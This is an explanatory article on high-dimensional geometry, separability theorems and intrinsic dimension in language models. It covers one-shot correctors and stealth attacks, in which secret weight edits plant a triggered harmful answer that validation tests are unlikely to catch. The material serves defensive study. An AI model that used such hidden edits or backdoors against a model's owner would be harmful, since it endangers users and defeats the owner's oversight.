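# Concentration of measure in AI oversight: cheap corrections and hidden weight tampering

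## Why points in high dimensions are easy to separate

Concentration of measure is the tendency of random points in a space of many dimensions to lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and nearly at right angles to one another. As a result, a single flat boundary can usually separate one point from a very large set of others. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in such a space. Someone who can isolate the point for one input can change the network's response to that input while leaving its other responses almost unchanged.

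Suppose a pharmacy chain answers customers' questions with a large language model, a neural network trained on a lot of text to continue a passage word by word. The model gives the wrong maximum daily dose for one painkiller. Retraining would be expensive and might add new mistakes, so the chain's engineers change a few of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its responses. The model now gives the right dose and answers every other question as it did before. Now suppose instead that the model was right from the start, but someone at the firm that redistributes it secretly made the same kind of change, so that it gives a dangerous dose in response to one question about one medicine.

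*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics for both cases. A stealth edit changes a few weights to alter the model's response to one chosen input, and is meant to leave its responses to all other inputs unchanged. A stealth attack is a stealth edit that someone makes secretly, against the interest of the model's owner. According to the paper, an attacker needs only a few runs of the model and no knowledge of its training data, and in many cases a laptop is enough. If the owner saw the planted answer, they might mistake it for a hallucination, a false or nonsensical statement that a language model produces without malicious interference.

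The owner is whoever is responsible for the model's behaviour, and the tamperer is whoever secretly changes the model. The owner's main defence is a validation set, a collection of inputs unknown to the tamperer that the owner uses to check that the model behaves as before.

### Weights, inputs and training data

Two better-known attacks have similar aims but work differently. In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model as it is, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it. The altered input, called an adversarial example, exploits a weakness already present in every copy of the model. In data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the training data, and ordinary training then builds the unwanted behaviour into the weights. Researchers had already used poisoning to plant backdoors in language models. A backdoor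 is hidden behaviour that only someone who knows the trigger or a secret key can reliably activate.

Weight tampering requires only write access to the finished model, and the input that triggers it can be an ordinary sentence. The three attacks also leave traces in different places. A tampered model will differ from a clean copy made before the tampering. A poisoned model has no earlier clean copy, because the fault entered during training. An adversarial attack leaves no trace in the weights.

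### Feature vectors and neurons

Each internal layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers called the feature vector. A neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its output is close to zero when the total is well below the threshold, and grows with the total above it. The neuron divides the space of feature vectors in two with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. A neuron that responds on only one side of this boundary is therefore a linear rule, and the question is how often such a rule can single out one feature vector.

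In a plane, a straight line usually cannot separate one point from all the others, because it can cut off a point at the edge of the group but not one in the middle. In many dimensions, almost all the points are near the edge. A ball of radius 0.9 fills $0.9^n$ of the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, which is 73 percent in three dimensions and about half of one percent in fifty. A point drawn uniformly from a 50-dimensional ball therefore almost certainly lies in the outermost tenth of its radius.

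In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) gives a standard bound of $2\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/2)$ on the probability that the cosine of the angle between them is at least $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability of a cosine of at least 0.1 in absolute value, meaning an angle about six degrees or more from a right angle, is at most about 1.3 percent. In 4,000 dimensions, the bound falls to about four in a billion.

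These effects were first studied in the statistical physics of gases, and the mathematician Paul Lévy proved the first general theorem about them. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) explains how they both hinder and help data analysis. When all distances between points are nearly equal, looking for the "nearest" example becomes close to meaningless, which is one form of the curse of dimensionality. But the same near-equality makes points easy to separate. The inner product of two vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add) equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Near the surface of the unit ball, the inner product is close to 0 for two different points and close to 1 for a point with itself, so a threshold almost anywhere in between will separate a point from the rest.

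### The ball argument

Fisher separability makes this exact. After centring the data (subtracting the mean) and scaling them so that they vary about equally in every direction, a point $y$ is separated from $x$ when

$$(x,y) < (y,y),$$

where the brackets stand for the inner product. The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose linear discriminant of 1936 reduces to this rule once the data have that form. The rule needs no search, since $y$ itself supplies the direction of the boundary.

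Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, give a short geometric proof that the rule seldom fails. Fix a point $x$ in the unit ball and ask where $y$ would have to lie for the discriminant built at $y$ to let $x$ through. Failure means $(x,y) \ge (y,y)$. Moving everything to one side and completing the square turns this into

$$\left\|y - \tfrac{x}{2}\right\| \le \tfrac{\|x\|}{2}.$$

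So the rule fails exactly when $y$ lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $x$. Inside that ball, the lines from $y$ to the origin and to $x$ meet at an obtuse angle, by the school theorem about angles in a semicircle. The ball has radius at most one half, and volume in $n$ dimensions is proportional to the $n$-th power of the radius, so it fills at most $2^{-n}$ of the unit ball. That is one eighth in three dimensions and less than one part in $10^{15}$ in fifty.

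The bound is largest when $x$ is on the surface of the ball. If $x$ is also uniform in the unit ball, then $\|x\|^n$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and averages one half, so the probability of failure for an ordered pair is exactly $2^{-(n+1)}$. The order matters because the rule built at $y$ can fail on $x$ even when the rule built at $x$ works on $y$.

Summing the probability of failure over the relevant pairs of points gives the expected number of failures. That number depends greatly on whether the goal is to isolate one particular point or to be able to isolate any of them.

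| Dimension | One point against the rest of a million | All ordered pairs among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 480,000 |
| 30 | 0.00047 | 470 |
| 40 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.45 |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

In 50 dimensions, we can expect every one of a million points to be separable from all the others. In 20 dimensions, the bound guarantees little even for a single point. The expected number of failures for that point is 0.48, which only guarantees that the chance of no failure is above 52 percent. The actual chance is higher because failures are concentrated among the few points that lie unusually close to the centre. By direct calculation, roughly one point in forty has any failures.

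The first half of the argument requires only $y$ to be random. The bound of $2^{-n}$ for each of the other points holds wherever they are in the ball, even if they are the feature vectors of a validation set that the owner chose carefully.

A working rule needs some margin, because a rounding error can push a feature vector on the boundary to the wrong side. The usual way to add one is to require $(x,y) < \alpha(y,y)$ with $\alpha$ below 1. The excluded ball then grows to a fraction of up to $(2\alpha)^{-n}$, and the argument stops working once $\alpha$ falls to one half. In 50 dimensions, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the bound on the expected number of failures over all pairs among a million points from 0.00044 to about 31, although the bound for a single point against the rest is still only 0.00003.

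### From Gaussian clouds to general theorems

Mathematicians knew part of this well before anyone applied it to correcting AI systems. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed in 1988 that if one draws up to $c\,2^{n/2}$ points uniformly from an $n$-dimensional ball, then with probability above $1-c^2$ each is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A flat boundary can separate each corner from all the other points. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, described the same effect for normally distributed points, where the line segment between a typical pair of points also stays on the surface of the hull. They then solved millions of optimisation problems with other kinds of random matrices and found the related thresholds in the same places. They left open which distributions share this behaviour.

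Those results establish that a separating boundary exists, but finding it may still take a lot of computation. The running time of a support vector machine, a standard method, grows in practice between the square and the cube of the number of data points. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that Fisher's explicit formula is enough. A stochastic separation theorem, as they defined it, bounds the probability that a simple linear rule can separate a random point from all others in a large random set. Their first theorems covered points distributed uniformly in a ball and points in a cube with independent coordinates. In one worked example, 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions are all separable from one another with probability above 99 percent.

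That estimate was very cautious. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, used the exact pair probability and got about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ points for the same dimension and confidence, with a slightly less strict form of separation. For uniform points, other linear rules are unlikely to do much better, because Fisher's one-line formula reaches Bárány and Füredi's limit of $2^{n/2}$, which is nearly the best possible for any linear rule. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin also concluded that the ability to correct an AI system in this way makes it possible to attack the system.

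### What the data have to look like

Real feature vectors are never uniformly distributed in a ball, so the theorems' usefulness depends on which other distributions they cover. Most versions require that the distribution has no heavy tails, meaning that points very far from the centre are rare, and that no region of small volume holds a large share of the probability.

The simplest extension keeps the points in the unit ball and lets their density exceed the uniform density by a factor that grows exponentially with dimension. Allowing a higher density reduces the number of points that can be separated. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) calculate that, for $\alpha = 0.8$ in 100 dimensions, a density up to 38,000 times the uniform one still allows separation of a random point from nearly $7 \times 10^{13}$ others with 99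 percent probability. Grechuk and colleagues calculate that this number drops to 828,000 if the density may peak at $3 \times 10^{12}$ times the uniform one.

Log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, include the normal distribution, the exponential distribution and uniform distributions on convex bodies. For this family as a whole, the guaranteed number of points grows only like $\exp(b\sqrt{n})$ for some constant $b$, much more slowly than the exponential growth in the ball. Grechuk and colleagues show with an example that this limit comes from the distributions themselves rather than from the proof. In their example, each coordinate follows a two-sided exponential distribution with variance 1, so a typical point has squared length about $n$. With a probability that shrinks only like $\exp(-4\sqrt{2n})$, the first coordinate of $y$ lies between $\sqrt n$ and $2\sqrt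 n$ while that of $x$ exceeds $3\sqrt n$. That one coordinate then adds at least $n$ to $(x,y)-(y,y)$, which is enough to cancel the typical contribution of all the others and undo the separation.

For distributions with thinner tails, called strongly log-concave, the number of separable points again grows exponentially with dimension. The normal distribution is the main case. In 100 dimensions, 14 million normally distributed points are separable with 99 percent probability. It takes about 200 dimensions to separate as many normally distributed points as can be separated in 100 dimensions when the points are uniformly distributed in a ball.

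For product distributions, where the coordinates are independent and bounded and each varies by at least some fixed amount, the number of points guaranteed to be separable also grows exponentially with dimension, but the constants in the early bounds were poor. The 2017 theorem covers only 141 points in 500 dimensions, even with the largest possible variance, though such a weak bound is not evidence that separation fails. In experiments on cubes of up to 5,000 dimensions, with 20,000 points in each sample, Gorban and Tyukin found separation much more often than their estimates guaranteed.

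The most general condition is "smeared absolute continuity", which Gorban and colleagues proposed in 2018 as an answer to Donoho and Tanner's open problem. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set of zero volume has zero probability. The smeared version requires that a convex set with exponentially small volume also has exponentially small probability. Specifically, if the set occupies at most a fraction $A^n$ of the ball's volume, its probability must be at most $CB^n$, wherever the other points lie. The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on the dimension $n$, and $B$ is below 1. Under this condition, an exponentially large random set is linearly separable with high probability, though perhaps not by Fisher's formula.

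This theorem answers the question of principle but is less useful for engineering. The number of points it allows grows by a factor of at most 1.05 per dimension. In 100 dimensions that is about 130 points, but any 101 points that do not share a hyperplane are linearly separable there even without the theorem. The result becomes strong only at around 1,000 dimensions, where the limit is near $10^{21}$ points.

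### How clusters break the guarantee

The condition most likely to fail in practice is the one that rules out small regions with large probability. An invented example has 10,000 cluster centres placed at random at distance 1 from the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with 100 points scattered uniformly in a ball of radius 0.01 around each, a million points in all. Points in different clusters are easy to separate because the cluster centres lie nearly at right angles. But for two points $x$ and $y$ in the same cluster, $(x,y)$ and $(y,y)$ are both almost exactly 1. Which is larger depends mainly on which point is farther from the origin, and each is about equally likely to be.

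The probability of failure for a pair in the same cluster is about 41 percent. A rule built at one point therefore also catches, on average, 41 of its 99 neighbours, and the million points contain about 41 million failing ordered pairs. For a million uniform points in 1,000 dimensions, the expected number of such pairs would be below $10^{-289}$.

This example violates the assumption of bounded density. Each small ball holds one ten-thousandth of the points in $10^{-2000}$ of the volume, so the density there is $10^{1996}$ times the uniform density. The theorem for bounded densities allows at most $2^{1000}$ times the uniform density, or about $10^{301}$, up to a constant factor.

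Grechuk and colleagues prove a theorem for mixtures of strongly log-concave clusters. It applies when every cluster's centre is closer to the origin than $\alpha$ times the average distance of any cluster's points from the origin. Broad clusters near the middle of the data easily meet this condition. For tight clusters far from the middle, the two distances are almost the same, and the bound becomes useless.

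Trained networks probably contain clusters. Gorban and colleagues point out that training can produce them by drawing the representations of similar inputs together and pushing those of dissimilar inputs apart. In the pharmacy example, the closest neighbours of the faulty question are presumably rewordings of it and questions about the doses of similar painkillers. A clumsy repair would damage the answers to these questions first.

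Moving the origin to the centre of a cluster reduces the failure probability for a pair of its points from 41 percent to $2^{-1001}$, because the cluster's points are again uniform in a ball centred on the origin. Gorban and colleagues therefore recommend finding the clusters first, then training a classifier to assign each new input to its cluster, and then applying Fisher's rule within that cluster. This requires more than a single neuron, and it still requires the points of a cluster to differ from one another in many directions.

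Points in tighter clusters need more dimensions to be separable. Grechuk and colleagues modelled 100,000 points in arbitrary positions in a unit ball, each displaced at random within its own small ball, with the discriminant centred on the original position. When the small balls have radius one half, 1,000 dimensions guarantee separation of the whole set with probability 0.9998. At radius one fifth, the theorem gives a probability of 0.95 in 5,000 dimensions, and at one tenth it takes 20,000 dimensions to reach 0.96. These figures count only dimensions in which the points vary, and a trained model's feature vectors may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

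## Measuring whether a model's features are high-dimensional enough

Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights Meta published in 2024, represents an input at each layer with 4,096 numbers. Its feature vectors do not fill a ball in 4,096 dimensions; if they did, a corrector could easily single out any of them. The number of coordinates gives little idea of how far the vectors are from filling the ball. For example, the invented clusters in the previous section had 1,000 coordinates, but Fisher's rule often failed within them.

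The number of coordinates can be a poor guide to how separable points are, even when the data has no clusters. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers two classes of points, each drawn uniformly from its own unit ball, and separates them with the best flat boundary, halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, this boundary classifies almost every point correctly once the centres are more than a certain distance apart. Below that distance, its accuracy drops sharply towards 50%. In one dimension, it makes no mistakes if the centres are at least 2 apart, because the balls no longer overlap. High dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for separating the classes accurately. The same researchers also found that adding products of the existing coordinates to points from a ball made the points easier to separate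 up to a certain degree of product and harder beyond it.

### A dimension defined by separability

Their remedy was to define dimension by separability itself. Draw two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ independently from the same distribution $D$, and find how often the rule built at $y$ fails to cut off $x$. In the form that Sutton and colleagues use for language models, the intrinsic dimension is

$$n(D,\delta) = -1-\log_2 P\big(\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge \delta\big),$$

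where the angle brackets stand for the inner product and $\delta$ is a threshold. At $\delta=0$ the event in the formula is exactly a failure of Fisher separability. For uniform points in a $d$-dimensional ball its probability is $2^{-(d+1)}$, as the ball argument showed, so $n=d$. Each further unit of $n$ halves the share of inseparable pairs. The lowest possible value is −1, when every pair fails, and the value is infinite when no pair can fail. The invented clusters score about 13.6, since two of their points share a cluster about once in 10,000 draws and then fail 41 percent of the time.

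Measuring dimension in language models requires a threshold $\delta$ other than zero. These models rescale feature vectors before passing them to the neurons, and once we undo some learned stretching, the vectors all lie on a sphere of radius 1. On that sphere, $\langle x-y,y\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $y$, minus 1, so it reaches 0 only if the two vectors coincide. At $\delta=0$, even points spread uniformly around a circle therefore have infinite dimension. A negative $\delta$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as inseparable. At $\delta=-0.02$, the cosine must be at least 0.98, so the angle between them can be at most about 11.5 degrees.

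With a negative threshold, $n$ still measures how rare close pairs are, but it no longer counts directions. Points distributed uniformly on a sphere in nine-dimensional space have $n\approx 20.5$ at $\delta=-0.02$, and adding one more dimension raises $n$ by a little over two. This makes a value of $n$ hard to interpret without its threshold.

### Estimating it from prompts

The estimate needs no labels or training. Sutton and colleagues took 20,000 Wikipedia texts, cut each at a random length between 2 and 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and recorded one feature vector per text at the layer of interest. If the corrector will work on centred features, one first subtracts the mean vector. One then scales every vector to length 1 and computes the share of pairs whose cosine is at least $1+\delta$. Twenty thousand vectors form about 200 million pairs, which a graphics processor can compare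 in seconds.

Taking only one vector from each text makes the sample more representative. The formula assumes independent draws, but vectors from successive tokens of the same text depend on one another. For the centred version, the researchers computed the mean from 500 texts that they excluded from the evaluation.

### The selectivity bound

A corrector contains a detector, a neuron that should respond to the faulty input and to nothing else. Let $\tau$ be the feature vector of that input, scaled to length 1. The detector activates on another input when the cosine between that input's feature vector and $\tau$ is at least $1-\theta$, for some small $\theta$. On the unit sphere, the vectors that activate it form a cap centred on $\tau$. For $\theta=0.005$, the cap extends 5.7 degrees from its centre.

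Let $p$ be the probability that a random prompt lands in the cap. Two independent prompts both land there with probability $p^2$. But two points in one cap can be no farther apart than its opposite edges, so the angle between them is at most twice the angle from centre to edge. By the double-angle formula, their cosine is at least $2(1-\theta)^2-1$, and therefore

$$\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \;\ge\; 2(1-\theta)^2-2 \;=\; 2\theta(\theta-2).$$

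Call the right-hand side $\delta$. Whenever both prompts activate the detector, they form an inseparable pair at this threshold. So $p^2$ is at most the probability of such a pair, which by definition is $2^{-(1+n(D,\delta))}$, and

$$p \;\le\; 2^{-\frac12(1+n(D,\delta))}.$$

The bound has a square root because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the position of the trigger, and removing it would require further information. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 falls into a single tight cluster and all the others lie far apart. The share of close pairs is then one in a million, the bound is one in 1,000, and a trigger in the middle of the cluster reaches that bound. Most triggers activate much less often than the bound allows. If the trigger is a random prompt from $D$, its average activation rate equals the share of pairs with a cosine of at least $1-\theta$, with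 no square root.

In the pharmacy example, $\tau$ belongs to the question about the painkiller, and the bound limits how often other customers' questions will set off the correction. The argument also works with the roles exchanged, when the test prompt is fixed and a tamperer draws the trigger at random from some distribution $T$. Any two triggers whose detectors respond to that test prompt must lie close to each other, so the probability that the test sets off the hidden response is at most $2^{-(1+n(T,\delta))/2}$. The quantity that limits how often an owner's correction misfires therefore also limits how often a given test exposes tampering. Sutton and colleagues conclude that models that are easier to edit are also more vulnerable to stealth attacks.

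The same formula applies in both cases, but to different clouds of points. The owner can measure $n$ for ordinary prompts but can only guess at $T$, because the tamperer chooses it. A low $n$ for ordinary prompts makes the upper bound too weak to be useful, but it doesn't show that an attack would fail, because a trigger far from anything customers write might still be highly selective.

### How many prompts a guarantee needs

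Guaranteeing that at most one prompt in a million activates the detector requires $2^{-(1+n)/2} = 10^{-6}$, which gives $n = 2\log_2(10^6)-1$, or about 39.

Twenty thousand prompts are too few to establish such a value. If one of their 200 million pairs is close, the estimate is $n\approx 26.6$ and the bound is 0.00007. If no pair is close, the formula gives an infinite dimension and a bound of zero, but only because the sample is limited. A cluster that makes up one in 20,000 of all prompts contributes one prompt to the sample on average, and a close pair requires two, so about 74 percent of samples would contain no close pair from that cluster. As a rule of thumb, $N$ prompts cannot support a bound much below $1/N$, which here is 0.00005.

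Finding no close pairs in a sample also limits how often any trigger can activate. If a trigger has activation rate $p$, a sample of $N$ prompts with no close pairs contains at most one prompt from that trigger's cap. The chance of this is about $(1+Np)e^{-Np}$, which falls to 5 percent when $Np$ is 4.74. So 20,000 prompts without a close pair rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any trigger with a rate above 0.00024. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 4.7 million prompts. Testing 20,000 prompts on one known detector and seeing no activation rules out rates above 0.00015. The pair count is a little weaker than this direct test, but it covers all possible triggers at once. The 2023 paper by Sutton and colleagues left open how accurately one can estimate $n$ from a sample.

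### Three language models, layer by layer

Sutton and colleagues published worst-case activation rates for one layer each of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, measured at $\theta=0.005$ with centred features. GPT-J is a 2021 model with six billion weights. Mamba is not a transformer, and instead updates a running internal state as it processes text. Solving the bound for $n$ converts each rate into a dimension. The factual prompts are short statements for the model to complete, such as "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is".

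| Model and layer | Coordinates | $n$, Wikipedia | Guaranteed rate | $n$, factual prompts | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 4,096 | 20.0 | 0.07% | 17.2 | 0.18% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 4,096 | 16.7 | 0.22% | 16.1 | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 0.05% | 14.4 | 0.48% |

All six values are far below 39. If the pharmacy chain received a million questions a month, and they were as varied as Wikipedia texts, Llama's guarantee would still allow the worst possible trigger to set off the wrong answer on 700 of them. The guarantee is based on the share of close pairs, which is about five in ten million, so a trigger drawn at random from the same texts would misfire less than once in a million questions on average.

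The Llama figure also rests on only about 90 close pairs out of 190 million. Fourteen texts with nearly identical feature vectors would be enough to produce that many. The sample could plausibly include such a group, since some texts were only two or three tokens long and many encyclopedia articles open alike.

In all three models, intrinsic dimension is low in the early layers and peaks about halfway through. In Mamba's early layers, it is low enough that detectors for different corrections interfere with one another noticeably more often. The threshold matters at least as much as the layer. With $\theta=0.005$, which gives a cap of 5.7 degrees, the guaranteed rate approaches zero in the middle and later layers. Raising $\theta$ to 0.05 widens the cap to 18 degrees, and the guaranteed rate is then around 10 percent or worse in most layers, which corresponds to an $n$ of 5.6 or less.

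Image networks show a similar gap between coordinates and usable dimension. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021) reports on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its feature vectors have 128 coordinates, but on average only 8.87 were non-zero for a given image. This figure counts active coordinates and is not a value of $n$. Different images can activate different coordinates, so the full set of feature vectors may extend in many more than nine directions, although only about nine are active around any single image.

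In 2018, Gorban and colleagues measured separability on 13,233 photographs of faces. A face-recognition network gave each photograph 128 coordinates, and 57 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, were enough to describe them. The points were about as separable as uniform points on a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions. The range rose to 19 to 27 when the researchers counted only failures to separate photographs of different people, because the network had learned to place pictures of the same person close together.

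### The effect of centring

The feature vectors of a language model usually share a large common part. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers five model families and reports an average cosine above 0.85 between randomly chosen vectors in the middle layers of every model. For models trained on program code, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports averages above 0.74 in CodeLlama and above 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder at every layer. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would have an average cosine near zero.

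The common part makes points look closer together than they are. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the distance of the average vectors for different vocabulary items in GPT-2's last layer from their common mean is only about 0.3 times the mean's distance from the origin. If two vectors at that distance from the mean have deviations at right angles to it and to each other, their raw cosine is 0.92. The raw cosine reaches 0.98 when the angle between the deviations narrows to 41 degrees, but after centring the angle must narrow to 11.5 degrees. Many more pairs therefore count as inseparable in the raw data. The normalisation inside these models does not remove this effect, because it rescales each vector separately and never subtracts the mean of all the vectors.

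Sutton and colleagues report that, for layer 18 of GPT-J, $n$ is 13.9 in the feature space of GRACE, an earlier editing method that compares each input with stored examples, and 16.7 in the centred space. The increase in $n$ lowers the guaranteed rate from 0.57 to 0.22 percent.

The choice of vector can matter more than centring. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between a Mamba model's raw internal states for ten unrelated sentences. At a threshold of 0.98, every pair would fail and $n$ would take its minimum value of −1. The model's averaged outputs for the same sentences have a mean cosine of 0.453. The bound applies only to the vectors the detector receives, so those are the ones to measure. For the same reason, an estimate made after whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, cannot replace one made on those vectors. Gorban and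 colleagues whitened their face data, but the later definition omits whitening because it distorts the geometry.

### The effect of the prompts

Switching from Wikipedia text to short factual prompts lowers Mamba's $n$ from 20.9 to 14.4 and makes its guarantee almost ten times weaker. The factual prompts follow a few sentence patterns, so a model may well represent them with similar vectors. The pharmacy's engineers should expect a similar drop with questions about doses. A value measured on encyclopedia text would give them too much confidence. The theorem also would not cover their questions, because it holds only for prompts drawn from the distribution used to measure $n$.

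Repeated inputs can have a large effect on $n$. If 100 of the 20,000 prompts are copies of one text, $n$ cannot exceed 14.3, however varied the rest are. In the face data, two pairs of identical photographs under different names distorted the results at the strictest thresholds until Gorban and colleagues corrected the labels. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) also warns that irregular sampling can lower an estimate based on separability. Repeats belong in the sample if the owner wants to bound the share of customers affected, but not if the aim is to bound the share of distinct questions.

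### Measurements on newer models

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 use other definitions of dimension, and their results differ by more than a factor of ten. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) is the largest survey, covering 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion weights. Kim counted the principal components needed to reconstruct a layer's internal signals with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In 76 percent of the models, the middle third of the layers needed more components than the outer thirds, which fits the halfway peak in $n$. Llama 3 is among the exceptions, although its separability does peak near the middle.

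Kim also found that the profile across layers hardly depends on the text. For Qwen3-8B, the profiles from any two of six text collections, one of them Chinese, correlated at 0.94 or higher. The profile does depend on training, since a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91 percent of the available width and had no peak in the middle layers. This agrees with Sutton and colleagues' suggestion that training helps determine how editable and how vulnerable a model is.

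The number of principal components shows how many directions the data vary in, but not how tightly the data cluster. Describing the invented clusters would take nearly all 1,000 components, yet their $n$ is 13.6. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the contributions of a single layer in a Llama model occupy some 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. That finding is therefore compatible with a low $n$.

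Estimates based on the distances between nearest neighbours are much lower. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values mostly between 5 and 38 in models with up to 4,096 coordinates. Their similarity to the values of $n$ in the table is probably a coincidence, because $n$ changes with the threshold and a nearest-neighbour estimate has no such threshold.

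Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension can also depend heavily on calibration when vectors vary in length. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) generated such data with a known dimension of 70. Their estimator gave 22.8 with one calibration and 66.7 with another. After they divided out the differences in length, the first calibration gave 71.9.

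To use the selectivity bound on a newer model, an owner therefore has to count close pairs at the layer and threshold the corrector will use. Other interventions may depend on different properties. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found only a weak relationship between intrinsic dimension and how well one can steer Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models through their internal signals.

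## Correcting one error without retraining

A corrector is a small added device that recognises a known error from the model's signals and replaces the output. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) describes a corrector with two parts, a classifier that separates situations where a mistake is likely from normal ones, and a new decision rule for the situations where it is likely. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) adds that a corrector should be simple, learn in one step, and preserve the system's existing skills and all earlier corrections. In the pharmacy example, the classifier has to recognise the question about the painkiller, and the new rule supplies the right dose.

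### Building an external corrector

The engineers run the question that produced the error through the model and record its feature vector $y$ at one layer. They also record the feature vectors of many normal cases, which are questions the model answers acceptably. They then compute the mean $m$ of these normal vectors and their covariance matrix $S$, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

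Next they centre the data on $m$, find the principal components, discard those with very little variance and divide each remaining one by its standard deviation. Discarding the low-variance components keeps the corrector stable. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, scaling stretches it a hundred times as much, and small fluctuations in it could then determine whether the corrector intervenes. Gorban and colleagues follow a common rule and keep only components with at least a tenth of the largest variance.

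Fisher's discriminant then gives the direction of the boundary directly, and the corrector intervenes on an input $x$ when

$$\langle w,\,x-m\rangle \;\ge\; \alpha\,\langle w,\,y-m\rangle, \qquad w=S^{-1}(y-m),$$

where $S^{-1}$ covers only the components that the engineers kept. In the scaled coordinates, this is Fisher's rule with the margin $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ slightly below 1 also catches close neighbours of the error. Because $m$ and $S$ depend only on the normal cases, the engineers compute them once, and each later correction takes a single multiplication of a matrix by a vector.

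The replacement output can be simple. The software around the model could display a pharmacist-approved answer whenever the corrector intervenes, without changing the model.

The engineers need new questions to test for side effects, because the original normal cases helped set the boundary. The corrector changes nothing unless it intervenes, so they only have to count how often it does. The most useful questions are the ones closest to the error, such as those about doses of similar painkillers.

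### A pedestrian detector from 2016

An early experiment, now of historical interest, shows how much the scaling matters. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) trained the image network VGG-11 to detect pedestrians on 114,000 images with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. Its feature vectors had 4,096 coordinates. On separate test images, the network sometimes reported a pedestrian where there was none. The researchers picked 25 of these false alarms at random and built a one-neuron corrector for each, which had to reject that false alarm and accept all 114,000 pedestrian images.

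Correctors that used centred, unscaled data rejected every false alarm, but on average they also rejected 2.1 percent of the real pedestrians, or about 2,400 images. After the researchers reduced the data to 50 principal components and used Fisher's formula, all 25 correctors rejected their false alarm and accepted every pedestrian. The result was the same with 2,000 components.

For uniform points in a 50-dimensional ball, the expected number of failures against 114,000 points would be at most one ten-billionth. But by one standard test, these data have only 13 meaningful components, and in 13 dimensions the bound rises to 14 failures. The false alarms may have been easier to separate than random points because they were not pictures of pedestrians.

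The 114,000 pedestrians had also been used to calculate the mean and the covariance matrix, so a street video from Nottingham served as a fresh test. The network found 2,896 of the video's 4,039 images of pedestrians and raised 189 false alarms. A one-neuron corrector could remove a single false alarm without losing any correct detections. It could not recover the 1,143 pedestrians the network had missed, because it only examined images in which the network had reported a pedestrian.

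### A detector and a replacement inside a language model

Correcting a pedestrian detector only requires changing a yes to a no, but correcting a language model requires producing new text. A corrector inside the model does this by changing the feature vector at one layer and letting the later layers turn it into words. The corrector needs both the detector neuron and an output vector, which is added to the feature vector when the neuron fires.

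Sutton and colleagues put these pairs into an extra block, called a jet-pack, about halfway through the model. The block subtracts the mean feature vector, scales the result to length 1 and passes it to one detector for each correction. A detector outputs exactly zero below its threshold, so its correction adds nothing. The researchers find the output vector by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps until the model gives the desired answer.

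A detector and its output vector can also replace an existing neuron, which makes the correction an in-place edit. In one example, Mamba completed "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" with "Armenian", while the dataset expected "French". After the edit, the model answered "French", and its later layers continued the text to fit that answer, adding that he was born in Paris.

With a threshold of 0.005 and no centring, the detector responds only to vectors whose cosine with its target is at least 0.995, the 5.7-degree cap described earlier. In three dimensions, this cap covers 0.25% of the sphere, and each further dimension reduces that share more than tenfold. Real feature vectors are not spread evenly over the sphere, so the selectivity bound depends on their measured dimension.

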